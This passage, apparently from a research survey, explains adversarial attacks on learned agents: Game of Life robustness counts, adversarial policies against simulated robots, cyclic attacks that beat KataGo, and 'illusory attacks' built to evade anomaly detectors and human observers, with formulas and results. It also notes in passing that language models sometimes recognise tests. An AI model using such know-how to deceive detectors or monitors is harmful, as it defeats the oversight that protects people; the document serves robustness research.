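The patch can also serve as a seal. Salo and Törmä show how to join overlapping copies into a closed ring at least 22 cells thick, with room inside for other patterns. No information can cross the ring without permanently destroying it, so if the ring is intact at step 1,000, nothing outside it has affected the interior since step 0. A glider can break the ring, so it does not keep intruders out. The guarantee covers every embedded perturbation, including any an adversary could arrange by filling the rest of the infinite board. It does not cover edits made from outside the world, because a tester can flip a cell in the interior and leave the ring untouched.

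### Everything that can touch a glider

Proofs like these show what is possible, but not how common it is. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul obtained exact numbers for the glider in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They considered a region of 78 cells, which covers the glider and two surrounding layers. The second layer matters because a moving glider enters cells of the first layer, whose next states depend partly on the second.

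| Arrangements of the 78 cells | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Glider in the centre, still a glider at the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| Glider in the centre, destroyed at the next step | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the centre | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

When a glider is present, it survives in about 0.13% of arrangements, or one in 786. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider responds to its own state and the first layer of surrounding cells, but not to the second layer. Because the second layer also affects whether the glider survives, two situations that are identical from the glider's position can end differently.

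The count also depends on a strict definition of survival, under which a glider is destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even if it would immediately re-form. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a more lenient rule would change the result. Under the strict rule, an eater would "die" each time it absorbed a glider, whereas Krakovna and Kumar's definition depends only on where the run ends up.

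The 0.13% gives every arrangement the same weight, so on average half of the surrounding cells are live. In an actual game, a board that starts at random soon thins out into small, scattered patterns separated by a lot of empty space, where a glider always survives. The 0.13% is therefore not a glider's chance of surviving a step in an actual game. The 78 cells fit inside a nine-by-nine square, and Beer's search had found no orphans of that size, so as far as that search shows, Life can produce every one of these arrangements. It produces some far more often than others, though, and the count doesn't measure how often.

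An exhaustive count can also compare a disturbance that a tester keeps renewing with one that the world carries forward. Suppose a glider starts in one of its two basic shapes, on a board that is empty apart from the glider and the 24 cells of the first layer. Of the possible arrangements of those cells, 72,440 leave a glider at the next step. If the tester then lets the rule run, only 4,458 of these still have a glider after two steps, and 2,241 after more than ten.

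If the tester instead resets the surroundings from outside at every step, the same glider can go through 208 different five-step sequences of shape and direction. If the tester sets the surroundings only once, five of those sequences remain possible. The glider is still capable of the other 203, in the sense that it would go through them if the cells around it took the required values. Repeated outside edits would reveal these sequences, but no starting board of this kind produces them.

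### Recovering from flipped cells

Flipping a single cell is the smallest outside edit in Life, and few patterns withstand it. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) applied various perturbations to many self-maintaining patterns and found that resilience was rare, although some structural features improved it. According to an online summary of the paper, they added or killed one or two live cells in a pattern, then compared the outcome with the original using three measures of similarity.

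No stable pattern was the most resilient to more than one type of perturbation, and a pattern that did well on one measure rarely did well on the others. Symmetry did not make patterns more resilient. Patterns with about half their cells live seemed more resilient, and one half is also the highest density a stable pattern can have if it fills the whole plane.

The ranking in Cika and colleagues' study suggests that the block, which withstands deletions but not additions, is typical of stable patterns. Even among outside edits of one or two cells, how well a pattern withstands one type is a poor guide to how well it withstands another, so a single robustness score would hide most of these differences.

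In 2021, a reader of Krakovna and Kumar's post called it an open problem whether any pattern can recover no matter which single cell is flipped. LifeWiki's list of solved and open problems doesn't include this question, so it is unclear whether anyone has found such a pattern.

The list marks two similar problems as open, both about embedded perturbations. One is Conway's *immovable object* from 1972, a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes, no matter what is outside the boundary. The other is a pattern that can destroy any single glider, from any direction and at any offset, with no lasting effect on itself.

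These problems require different ways of checking a proposed solution. Only finitely many single-cell flips can affect a finite pattern, so a program can try them all, although some boards may have to run for a long time. An immovable object has to withstand infinitely many contexts, so test runs can't cover them all and checking it requires a proof.

The same reader sketched a design for the glider problem. A wall around the pattern would collapse in the same way wherever a glider hit it, and the collapse would trigger machinery inside to rebuild the wall. Repairs would be so slow that a second glider could still destroy the pattern a million steps later. The design could therefore pass a test with a budget of one glider but fail a test with a budget of one glider every million steps.

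### Creatures from search and training

People found gliders and blocks by watching the game, and nobody selected them for robustness. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024), Hamon and colleagues used machine learning to look for patterns that hold together when disturbed. They worked in Lenia, a relative of Life in which a cell can take any value between 0 and 1. Their search adjusted both the rule and the starting pattern, and it favoured patterns that could travel among obstacles without falling apart.

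The obstacles are embedded perturbations because they are on the grid from the start. The creatures also coped with disturbances that were not used in the search, including changes of scale and random updating, in which only some cells change at each step. Random updating alters the dynamics themselves, so no arrangement of obstacles could have the same effect. Selecting for robustness to embedded perturbations thus gave these creatures some protection against changes from outside. Obstacle training may not do the same elsewhere, because the search could also select a rule that made disturbances easier to survive, and the physics of a real system can't be selected.

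Randazzo and colleagues tried both routes of attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (Distill, 2021). In a neural cellular automaton, every cell runs the same small neural network, which updates the cell from its own state and its neighbours' states. In one of the automata they attacked, the cells that make up a handwritten digit exchange signals until they all give the same label for the digit. The researchers replaced a small share of these cells with adversarial ones trained to make the whole group classify every digit as an eight. The remaining cells kept their original network, and the adversarial cells could influence them only as neighbours.

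The other attack multiplied every cell's internal state by a learned matrix at each step, so it needed no hostile cells. It could make an automaton that normally grows a picture of a green lizard produce a red one, or one without a tail.

To an ordinary cell, the hostile neighbours are an embedded perturbation and the matrix is an outside edit. The two need different defences. Cells might learn to give less weight to a neighbour whose signals disagree with everyone else's, but this would not help a cell whose own memory has been altered. The hostile cells run a different network from the rest, however, so they are fully embedded only if the world's rules allow for two kinds of cell.

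### From toy worlds to AI systems

A single counterexample in Life can refute a general claim, such as the claim that every outside edit has an embedded equivalent. But proportions counted in Life do not apply to other systems. The survival rate of one glider in 786, under equal weighting, depends on Conway's rule and the glider's shape, so it does not predict how a car's software or a language model would respond to random changes in its surroundings.

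Nobody can count every case for those systems either. The search of seven-by-seven patterns took years and covered 2⁴⁹ cases, while there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels. We also have no complete set of rules for road traffic, or for the people whose emails a language-model agent reads. A proof about a driving simulator applies to real roads only if someone shows that they behave like the simulator.

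Researchers have also not yet found in Life the kind of agent that the two definitions were meant for. According to Salo and Törmä, no known pattern behaves predictably in a general context. The gliders and stable patterns in these studies respond only to cells that already touch them, so the results cannot show how much an agent gains from the warning that an embedded perturbation gives. Gliders also do not choose their targets, whereas the disturbance in a two-player game can be an opponent that has practised against this particular agent and learned its weaknesses.

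## Experiments with opponents who can only act in the shared world

### Changing what the agent sees

Research on opponents who can only act in the shared world grew out of attacks on an agent's observations. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked neural networks that had learned to play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. The games ran normally, but the attacker altered each screen image before the network received it.

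The basic method works from the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an action. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether making it brighter or darker would push the network away from the action it currently prefers. Every pixel then shifts by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and J measures how far the network's output is from its original choice. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on J, and the formula uses only the sign of that effect.

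With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the agents' scores by half or more in many cases. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the image erases a change this small. The attack did more damage when it concentrated the same total change in a few pixels. In one Pong example, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the network missed the real ball. Pong has only one ball, so the game could not have shown this image, although an attacker can also make false observations that fit a world's rules.

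An attacker who could not read the weights could train a separate network on the same game and use it to compute the changes. This was less effective but still lowered scores significantly in most games. Either way, the attacker needs access to the data passing from the game to the network.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that real attackers rarely have that access. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in the street, not by altering arbitrary pixels. A stock trader's orders appear in other people's market data, but the trader cannot edit how anyone else's orders appear. Gleave and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could cause the same kind of failure just by acting in the world the two agents share.

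### An opponent that never stands up

The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, two humanoid robots, a runner and a blocker, start face to face, and the runner wins by reaching a finish line behind the blocker. In *Kick and Defend*, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In a sumo game, a robot wins by staying on its feet after its opponent has fallen. Each robot observes its own joints, including the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

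The agent under attack is called the victim. Its policy is fixed, which is realistic for safety-critical systems because developers normally validate a model and then freeze it. The attacker controls the other robot and can watch the victim act as often as necessary, but cannot see the victim's weights or change its observations. These assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change form the threat model.

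The fixed policy makes the attacker's problem much simpler. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s and on both players' actions, a for the attacker and v for the victim. If T(s, a, v) gives the probabilities of each next state, the attacker faces these dynamics:

> T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where the victim's policy chooses v in state s.

From the attacker's side, the victim is now part of the environment, like gravity, and the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which only the attacker chooses actions. The attacker can therefore use standard reinforcement learning to find an adversarial policy, meaning one that makes this particular victim lose.

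The victims had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and were rewarded only for the result of each game. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the trained adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

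The adversary in *Kick and Defend* also won without standing. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost because they had never seen an opponent on the ground and would fail against anything unfamiliar. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. These won 30% to 50% of games in *Kick and Defend*, but less than 1% in sumo and *You Shall Not Pass*. A limp body on the floor was unfamiliar to the runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, but it rarely stopped the runner. To do that, the adversary needed particular postures that it had found by training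 against the runner.

### The masking test

A blocker on the ground could win by physically getting in the runner's way, or its posture could produce observations that make the runner's policy choose bad actions. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues froze the part of the runner's observation that gives the blocker's position, using values from a typical starting position. They left the blocker and the rest of the game unchanged.

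| What the runner sees of its opponent | Games won by a normal blocker | Games won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its actual position | 47% | 86% |
| A frozen starting position | 78% | At most 1% |

Freezing the view made the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, since seeing an opponent is useful. Against the adversary, however, the runner went from losing 86% of games to winning 99%. The adversary's body was still on the track and could have tripped the runner, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw. The runner's worse results against the normal blocker strengthen this conclusion, because they show that freezing the view did not simply make it a better runner. The other games showed the same trend less clearly.

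The attack in this experiment is embedded, but the test that explains it is an outside edit, which shows the runner a standing opponent when the opponent is lying down. No robot could do this by acting in the game. In causal terms, the edit is a do-operation on the runner's view of its opponent that leaves the physics of contact unchanged. An embedded test would have struggled to separate the effect of seeing the opponent from the effect of physical contact. For example, a screen between the robots would hide the blocker but also obstruct the runner.

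The frozen view can show by which of two routes the adversary's posture makes the runner fall. It doesn't identify which features of the posture matter, and it would be a poor test of the runner's normal performance, because no runner will encounter it in normal use. It isn't a practical defence either, since a runner that can't see its opponent loses 78% of games to a normal opponent.

An ideal decision-maker never does worse on average for having more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner had not learned what to ignore. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the risk grows with the number of observed quantities an opponent controls, and they compared humanoid sumo with a version for four-legged robots. The opponent's position takes 24 numbers to describe in the humanoid game and 15 in the four-legged one, where the adversary won far less often. This result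 fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

The results also show that these agents can't be ranked on a single scale. The adversary beats the ordinary runner, the runner with the frozen view beats the adversary, and a normal blocker beats the runner with the frozen view. Self-play relies on something close to a single scale, because an agent that keeps beating its earlier opponents is supposed to be getting harder to beat in general.

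### Retraining the victim

Training the runner further against the adversary that beat it reduced the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this, although the normal blocker still won more often than it had against the original runner.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and ran the attack again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but now they tripped the runner instead of making it fall without contact. The retraining seems to have protected the runner against attacks through its observations, but not against physical ones. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging and suggested that repeated retraining against varied opponents might protect against more attacks.

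However, these robots were not very good at their games. A policy that plays below human level might be easy to confuse just because it is weak, and then better training alone would remove the problem.

### Legal moves against a superhuman Go player

Go was a good game for testing that possibility because its best programs are far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program then searches possible continuations, and its amount of search is measured in visits, the number of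 positions it examines per move.

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack by Lan and colleagues (2022), who added two moves to a board to make KataGo play badly. The added moves gave KataGo a false history in which it had chosen a seemingly poor move one turn earlier. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would not need to trick it, since the attacker could make it resign.

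The attacker was less restricted in preparation than in play, and could run KataGo's network on any position, though without access to the weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new adversary loses almost every game to a strong opponent and learns little from those losses, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

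The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

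They repeated the attack on this defended version and got an adversary with a different strategy, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes. The adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't, and the adversary eventually captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

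This *cyclic attack* also worked with the passing rule removed, and more search didn't prevent it:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the cyclic adversary | Games played |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, so this attack needed much more computing power than the ones on the simulated robots.

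A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

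KataGo looks much stronger in an ordinary match. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win even with that advantage. By contrast, a player who knew KataGo's weakness could give it a nine-stone head start and still win.

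### Reachable positions that self-play rarely reaches

Every position in the cyclic attack can be reached by legal play, but such positions almost never occur in practice. *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, estimates that positions with such rings made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games, too few for the network to learn a general method for handling them. The counts of a glider's surroundings in Life showed a similar gap between what a world's rules allow and what usually happens in it. An adversary that searches for a victim's weaknesses will tend to find them in situations that are allowed but rare, because self-play tends to find and remove any weakness that comes up often.

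KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the attack, that the rings vary in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in whether the group inside can survive, and in many other ways. These differences combine into an enormous number of situations, many of which KataGo mishandles. An adversary usually settles on one or two of these and gains nothing by finding more once it is winning, so which ones it finds is largely chance.

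If this account is right, repairing one version of the weakness will leave others in place. In December 2022, the KataGo project began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. In the terms used for Life, this added new contexts to training without breaking any rules once play began. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

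### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough defences. They wanted a Go program that doesn't make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that nobody can beat reliably without using a lot of computing power to train an adversary. They also hoped that giving the program more time to search would overcome its remaining weaknesses.

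The first defence was KataGo's own training from cyclic positions, which had continued and expanded since 2022. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary, but further training against this network raised the adversary's win rate to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. Later networks also trained on positions from the newer attacks, but another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

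Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, the *gift attack*. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and plays as if it could take one back. Go's superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that superko blocks the recapture, and one of the adversary's groups that had seemed lost survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search than the cyclic attacks did.

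KataGo's developer investigated the gift attack with an outside edit, much as Gleave and colleagues had used the frozen view. The developer changed the superko rule but left the stones in place, and the network's predictions stayed the same, which showed that they did not depend on a rule that decided the game. The shape used in the attack often appears in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and superko affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. The developer's best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and never learned the exception.

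The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. The last adversary, trained with 26% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, still beat it in 90% of games. At 65,536 visits, the adversary won 42%.

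A separate adversary that took no part in the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the defended program's computing power. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. The arms race therefore gave some protection to a program that can search deeply, but little to one that has to move quickly.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer and might therefore have trouble recognising a ring that stretches across the board. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a transformer-based Go program to roughly the level of the best human players, but after further training, a version of the cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer,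 won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The network type was therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that choose moves the way it does.

One positive finding is that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. If researchers could generate varied attacks more efficiently, training against enough of them might eventually work.

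*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions with the ring already on the board, the original cyclic adversary succeeded 23.91% of the time against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. The mixed network evidently judges these rings better. But the adversary was fixed rather than retrained against the new network, and several of Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked strong until an adversary was trained against them.

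KataGo has since released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that they play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against cyclic attacks. Better average play did not protect the earlier networks, so these improvements are little evidence that the new ones would withstand a freshly trained adversary.

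### What the rules limit

Restricting an attacker to legal moves makes a failure easier to interpret. An outside edit can make success impossible, as blanking a Life board does, and so can an unrestrained adversary that designs the whole environment. The cyclic adversary starts from an empty board and loses to amateurs, so KataGo could have won those games by playing differently. Likewise, the runner with the frozen view got past the adversary on the ground, so it was possible for a runner to do so.

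Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as *exploitability*, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against a policy than it would gain against perfect play. An adversary that wins sets a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If it fails, the victim could still be very exploitable, because a better adversary might exist. In the nine-round arms race, three versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them. The final adversary beat all three, which suggests that the earlier adversaries had become stuck in training.

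This reasoning depends on the game being *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving isn't zero-sum. Even a perfect driver relies on other people's cooperation, and someone determined to cause a crash can ram a well-driven car. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason. A tester who uses a second vehicle to attack a self-driving car has to check separately whether any driver could have avoided the collision.

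The rules of a game also don't limit how an attacker prepares. The cyclic adversary made only legal moves, but it had trained against a private copy of KataGo's network, which an ordinary opponent would not have. A threat model therefore has to cover what the attacker knows as well as what it can do. In this case the knowledge was easy to pass on, since a person could learn the attack from game records and use it against programs that the adversary had never trained on. Yet KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. The 97% win rate measures how KataGo does against an opponent that knows the weakness, and is little guide to how often it would lose this way to players who don't.

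Observations that are possible within the shared world can also push an agent's network far outside the range in which training shaped its behaviour. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victims' networks, which are the values a network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to estimate how likely the activations from other games were. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely, even though the simulator's physics had produced every observation.

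However, unusual activations alone do not explain the failures. The randomly moving opponent caused activations that were almost as unlikely, yet it hardly ever won in two of the three humanoid games. In humanoid sumo, even some normal opponents caused activations as unlikely as the random one's. A monitor that flagged every unlikely activation would therefore raise an alarm in many games that the victim was about to win.

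Wang and colleagues looked for a more specific sign in KataGo. They took a position with a ring, changed one stone to break it, and compared the network's activations on the two boards. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few groups of values in the 26th differed sharply. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same groups in a similar way, which suggests they are involved in the weakness. As with the frozen view, the researchers found this by making a change no player could make during a game.

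## False observations that fit the world's rules

Huang and colleagues altered the screen images of Atari games without requiring that the game could have produced the altered images. An attacker with the same access can instead choose false observations that follow from one another as real ones would. Suppose someone breaks into a self-driving car's camera feed and replaces it with a simulated road that responds normally to the car's steering and brakes. This is an external perturbation, but the observations the car's software receives look like those from an ordinary drive.

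### A limit on each observation

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues added an attacker of this kind to the standard model. In their *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but what happens next depends on the true state and that action. For example, a car with a false GPS position may plan a route that would be safe from that position but hits a wall from its true one.

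For each state s, the attacker's budget is a set B(s) of false states that the attacker may show the agent. This set usually contains states close to s, such as positions within the GPS's margin of error. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process, as in the training of adversarial policies.

The agent's side of the problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing once an attacker misreports the states, while choosing actions at random still earns something. They also prove that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state. But the damage is limited if the agent acts similarly in s and in every state in B(s). They trained agents to do this, and the agents became considerably more robust.

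Because the budget applies to each step separately, an attacker can show the agent a pole leaning slightly too far left and, a moment later, slightly too far right, even if no real pole could move that fast.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, put the limit on whole trajectories instead. A trajectory τ is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. Let P(τ) be its probability without an attack and Q(τ) its probability, as the victim experiences it, under attack. An *ε-illusory attack* makes the victim's expected return (its total reward over a run) as low as possible while keeping

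> KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(τ) · ln(P(τ) / Q(τ)) ≤ ε.

The quantity on the left is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The ratio P(τ)/Q(τ) measures how strongly a trajectory counts as evidence that there is no attack, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over normal runs. The divergence is zero only if every trajectory is equally likely with and without the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a *perfect* illusory attack, and no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can detect it better than guessing. If ε is above zero, evidence builds up over independent runs because their divergences add.

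The divergence measures how closely an attack appears to follow the world's rules, regardless of how the attack is carried out. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), instead groups attacks by whether they target an agent's inputs or its environment's dynamics.

An attack can have a small divergence and still include impossible observations, because the divergence is an average over normal runs. Suppose an attacker leaves 99% of runs unchanged and shows the victim something impossible in the other 1%. The divergence is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, but a victim that knows the dynamics would recognise the attack the first time it happened. A limit of ε = 0 rules out such attacks.

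Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that for any such attacker, a larger decision process can include the attacker in its dynamics and give the victim the same observations and rewards. The Game of Life can be enlarged in the same way to include a list of scheduled edits. In the larger decision process, the state has to store the whole history of observations and actions, so it grows without limit.

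### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-step run. The world starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses one of two actions. The returns they report follow if the right action earns 2 points in the first state and half a point in the second, and a wrong action earns nothing. Without an attack, the victim always chooses correctly and averages 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

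An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, and the victim earns 0. But the victim sees the first state in two-thirds of runs instead of one-third, a change it can notice by counting.

To stay undetectable, the attacker must make each state appear as often as it really occurs. Out of 300 runs, about 100 start in the first state and 200 in the second. If the attacker disguises all 100 first-state runs as second-state ones, it must also disguise 100 of the 200 second-state runs as first-state ones. The victim chooses correctly only in the 100 second-state runs that the attacker leaves alone, so its average return is 100 × 1/2 ÷ 300 = 1/6.

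Lying less often would not help the attacker. If it lies with probability x in the first state, it must lie with probability x/2 in the second, and the victim's return is 1 − 5x/6, which is lowest when x = 1.

The attack is undetectable only if the victim does not learn its true score. In this framework, the victim's reward depends on what it observes, so false observations falsify the reward too. A separate, accurate record of the payoffs would soon expose the attack. A victim that only suspects an attack can protect itself by ignoring its observations and always taking the action that suits the first state. With these payoffs, that earns 2/3 on average, whatever the attacker shows.

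### Balancing an imaginary pole

In longer runs, each false observation must fit the ones before it and the victim's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum it applies a turning force to balance a pendulum. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, it makes a robot travel forwards.

In one perfect illusory attack, the attacker mirrors the first observation, so a pole that starts out leaning left appears to lean right. Mirrored starts are as common as the originals, so this looks normal. The attacker then applies the victim's actions to a second simulation, which starts from the false state. The victim is shown the results and balances the pole in this simulation while the real one falls.

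This attack replaces the observation completely. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers with per-step budgets of 0.05 and 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal observation is 1. The training penalised false observations that differed from what the simulator predicted from the previous false observation and the victim's action. This penalty was a substitute for the exact divergence, which is hard to calculate because every step depends on the whole history. Jain's (2024) master's thesis, *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the exact calculation from one time step to two.

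The victims had a detector that had learned what normal runs look like, with a threshold that gave false alarms in 3% of them. For comparison, Franzmeyer and colleagues used the attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), in which the attacker learns to minimise the victim's reward and isn't rewarded for keeping the false observations consistent. The table gives the victim's average score, with the share of runs that the detector flagged in brackets. The ordinary and trained illusory attacks had a budget of 0.2.

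| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Keeping the false observations consistent with the world's rules barely weakened the attack in CartPole but weakened it a lot in Hopper, where the perfect attack reduced the score by only 29%. With an attack budget of 0.05, the detector still flagged 76% to 100% of runs under the ordinary attack, but at most 1.5% under the illusory attack.

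In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged fewer attacked runs than normal ones. The attacker had apparently learned to produce observations more predictable than real ones, so a detector that also flagged unusually regular runs might have caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues had also tuned the attack in each task to this detector's sensitivity. The results therefore show that trained attacks can evade one good detector, while the claim that no detector would work applies only to perfect attacks.

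Ten graduate students also watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 81% of clips under the ordinary attack as different, compared with 32% under the illusory attack and 34% with no attack. With ten people and so many false alarms, the study could have missed a modest difference between the illusory attack and no attack, so it is stronger evidence that people can easily see ordinary attacks than that they can't see illusory ones.

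### What an inconsistent edit tests

A disturbance that breaks the world's dynamics leaves evidence that an agent can use to detect it. The agent may then be able to stop, switch to another sensor or call a person. Franzmeyer and colleagues modelled this by giving the attacker no credit for any run that the detector flagged, which reduced the scores of ordinary attacks to nearly zero.

That assumes the alarm comes in time and the victim has a safe action to take. In CartPole, the agent earns one point per step, so a score of 9 means the pole fell after about nine steps. An alarm at the end of such a run is useful to an investigator but comes too late to prevent the fall.

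An inconsistent edit therefore tests anomaly detection as well as robustness. An agent that passes may have coped with the false data, or it may have detected it and used a fallback. A tester can find out which by repeating the test with the detector switched off. An agent might also behave differently because it has noticed something artificial, much as language models sometimes recognise tests.

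A perfectly consistent edit removes this evidence, but it may also make success impossible. No policy can reliably balance a real pole if its observations describe an imaginary one. A failure on that test is a reason to protect the channel between the sensors and the agent, but only weak evidence about the policy's quality. Franzmeyer and colleagues also concluded that software defences alone might not be enough. Making the policy more robust helps when the attack budget is small. *Randomised smoothing*, a defence that adds random noise to observations, improved performance under attack by 61% on average at a budget of 0.05, and by 15% at 0.2.

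### Removing a pedestrian from the picture

Each observation in the four control tasks contains at most 17 numbers, whereas a camera image contains thousands of pixels. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that illusory attacks do not scale to images. They instead train a diffusion model, a type of AI image generator, to predict the next frame from recent ones. During the attack, they steer it towards frames that make the victim choose badly.

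They define a valid state as one that some policy can reach from an allowed start. Life researchers would call such a state reachable. Checking this is impractical for images, so they accept images that are close to valid ones, as estimated by a network trained to reproduce normal frames.

In one version of the attack, the car approaches a crossing and the attacker deletes the pedestrian from the image, leaving the rest as it is. In the other, the attacker shows an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. Sun and colleagues find that existing attacks manage at most two of three things:

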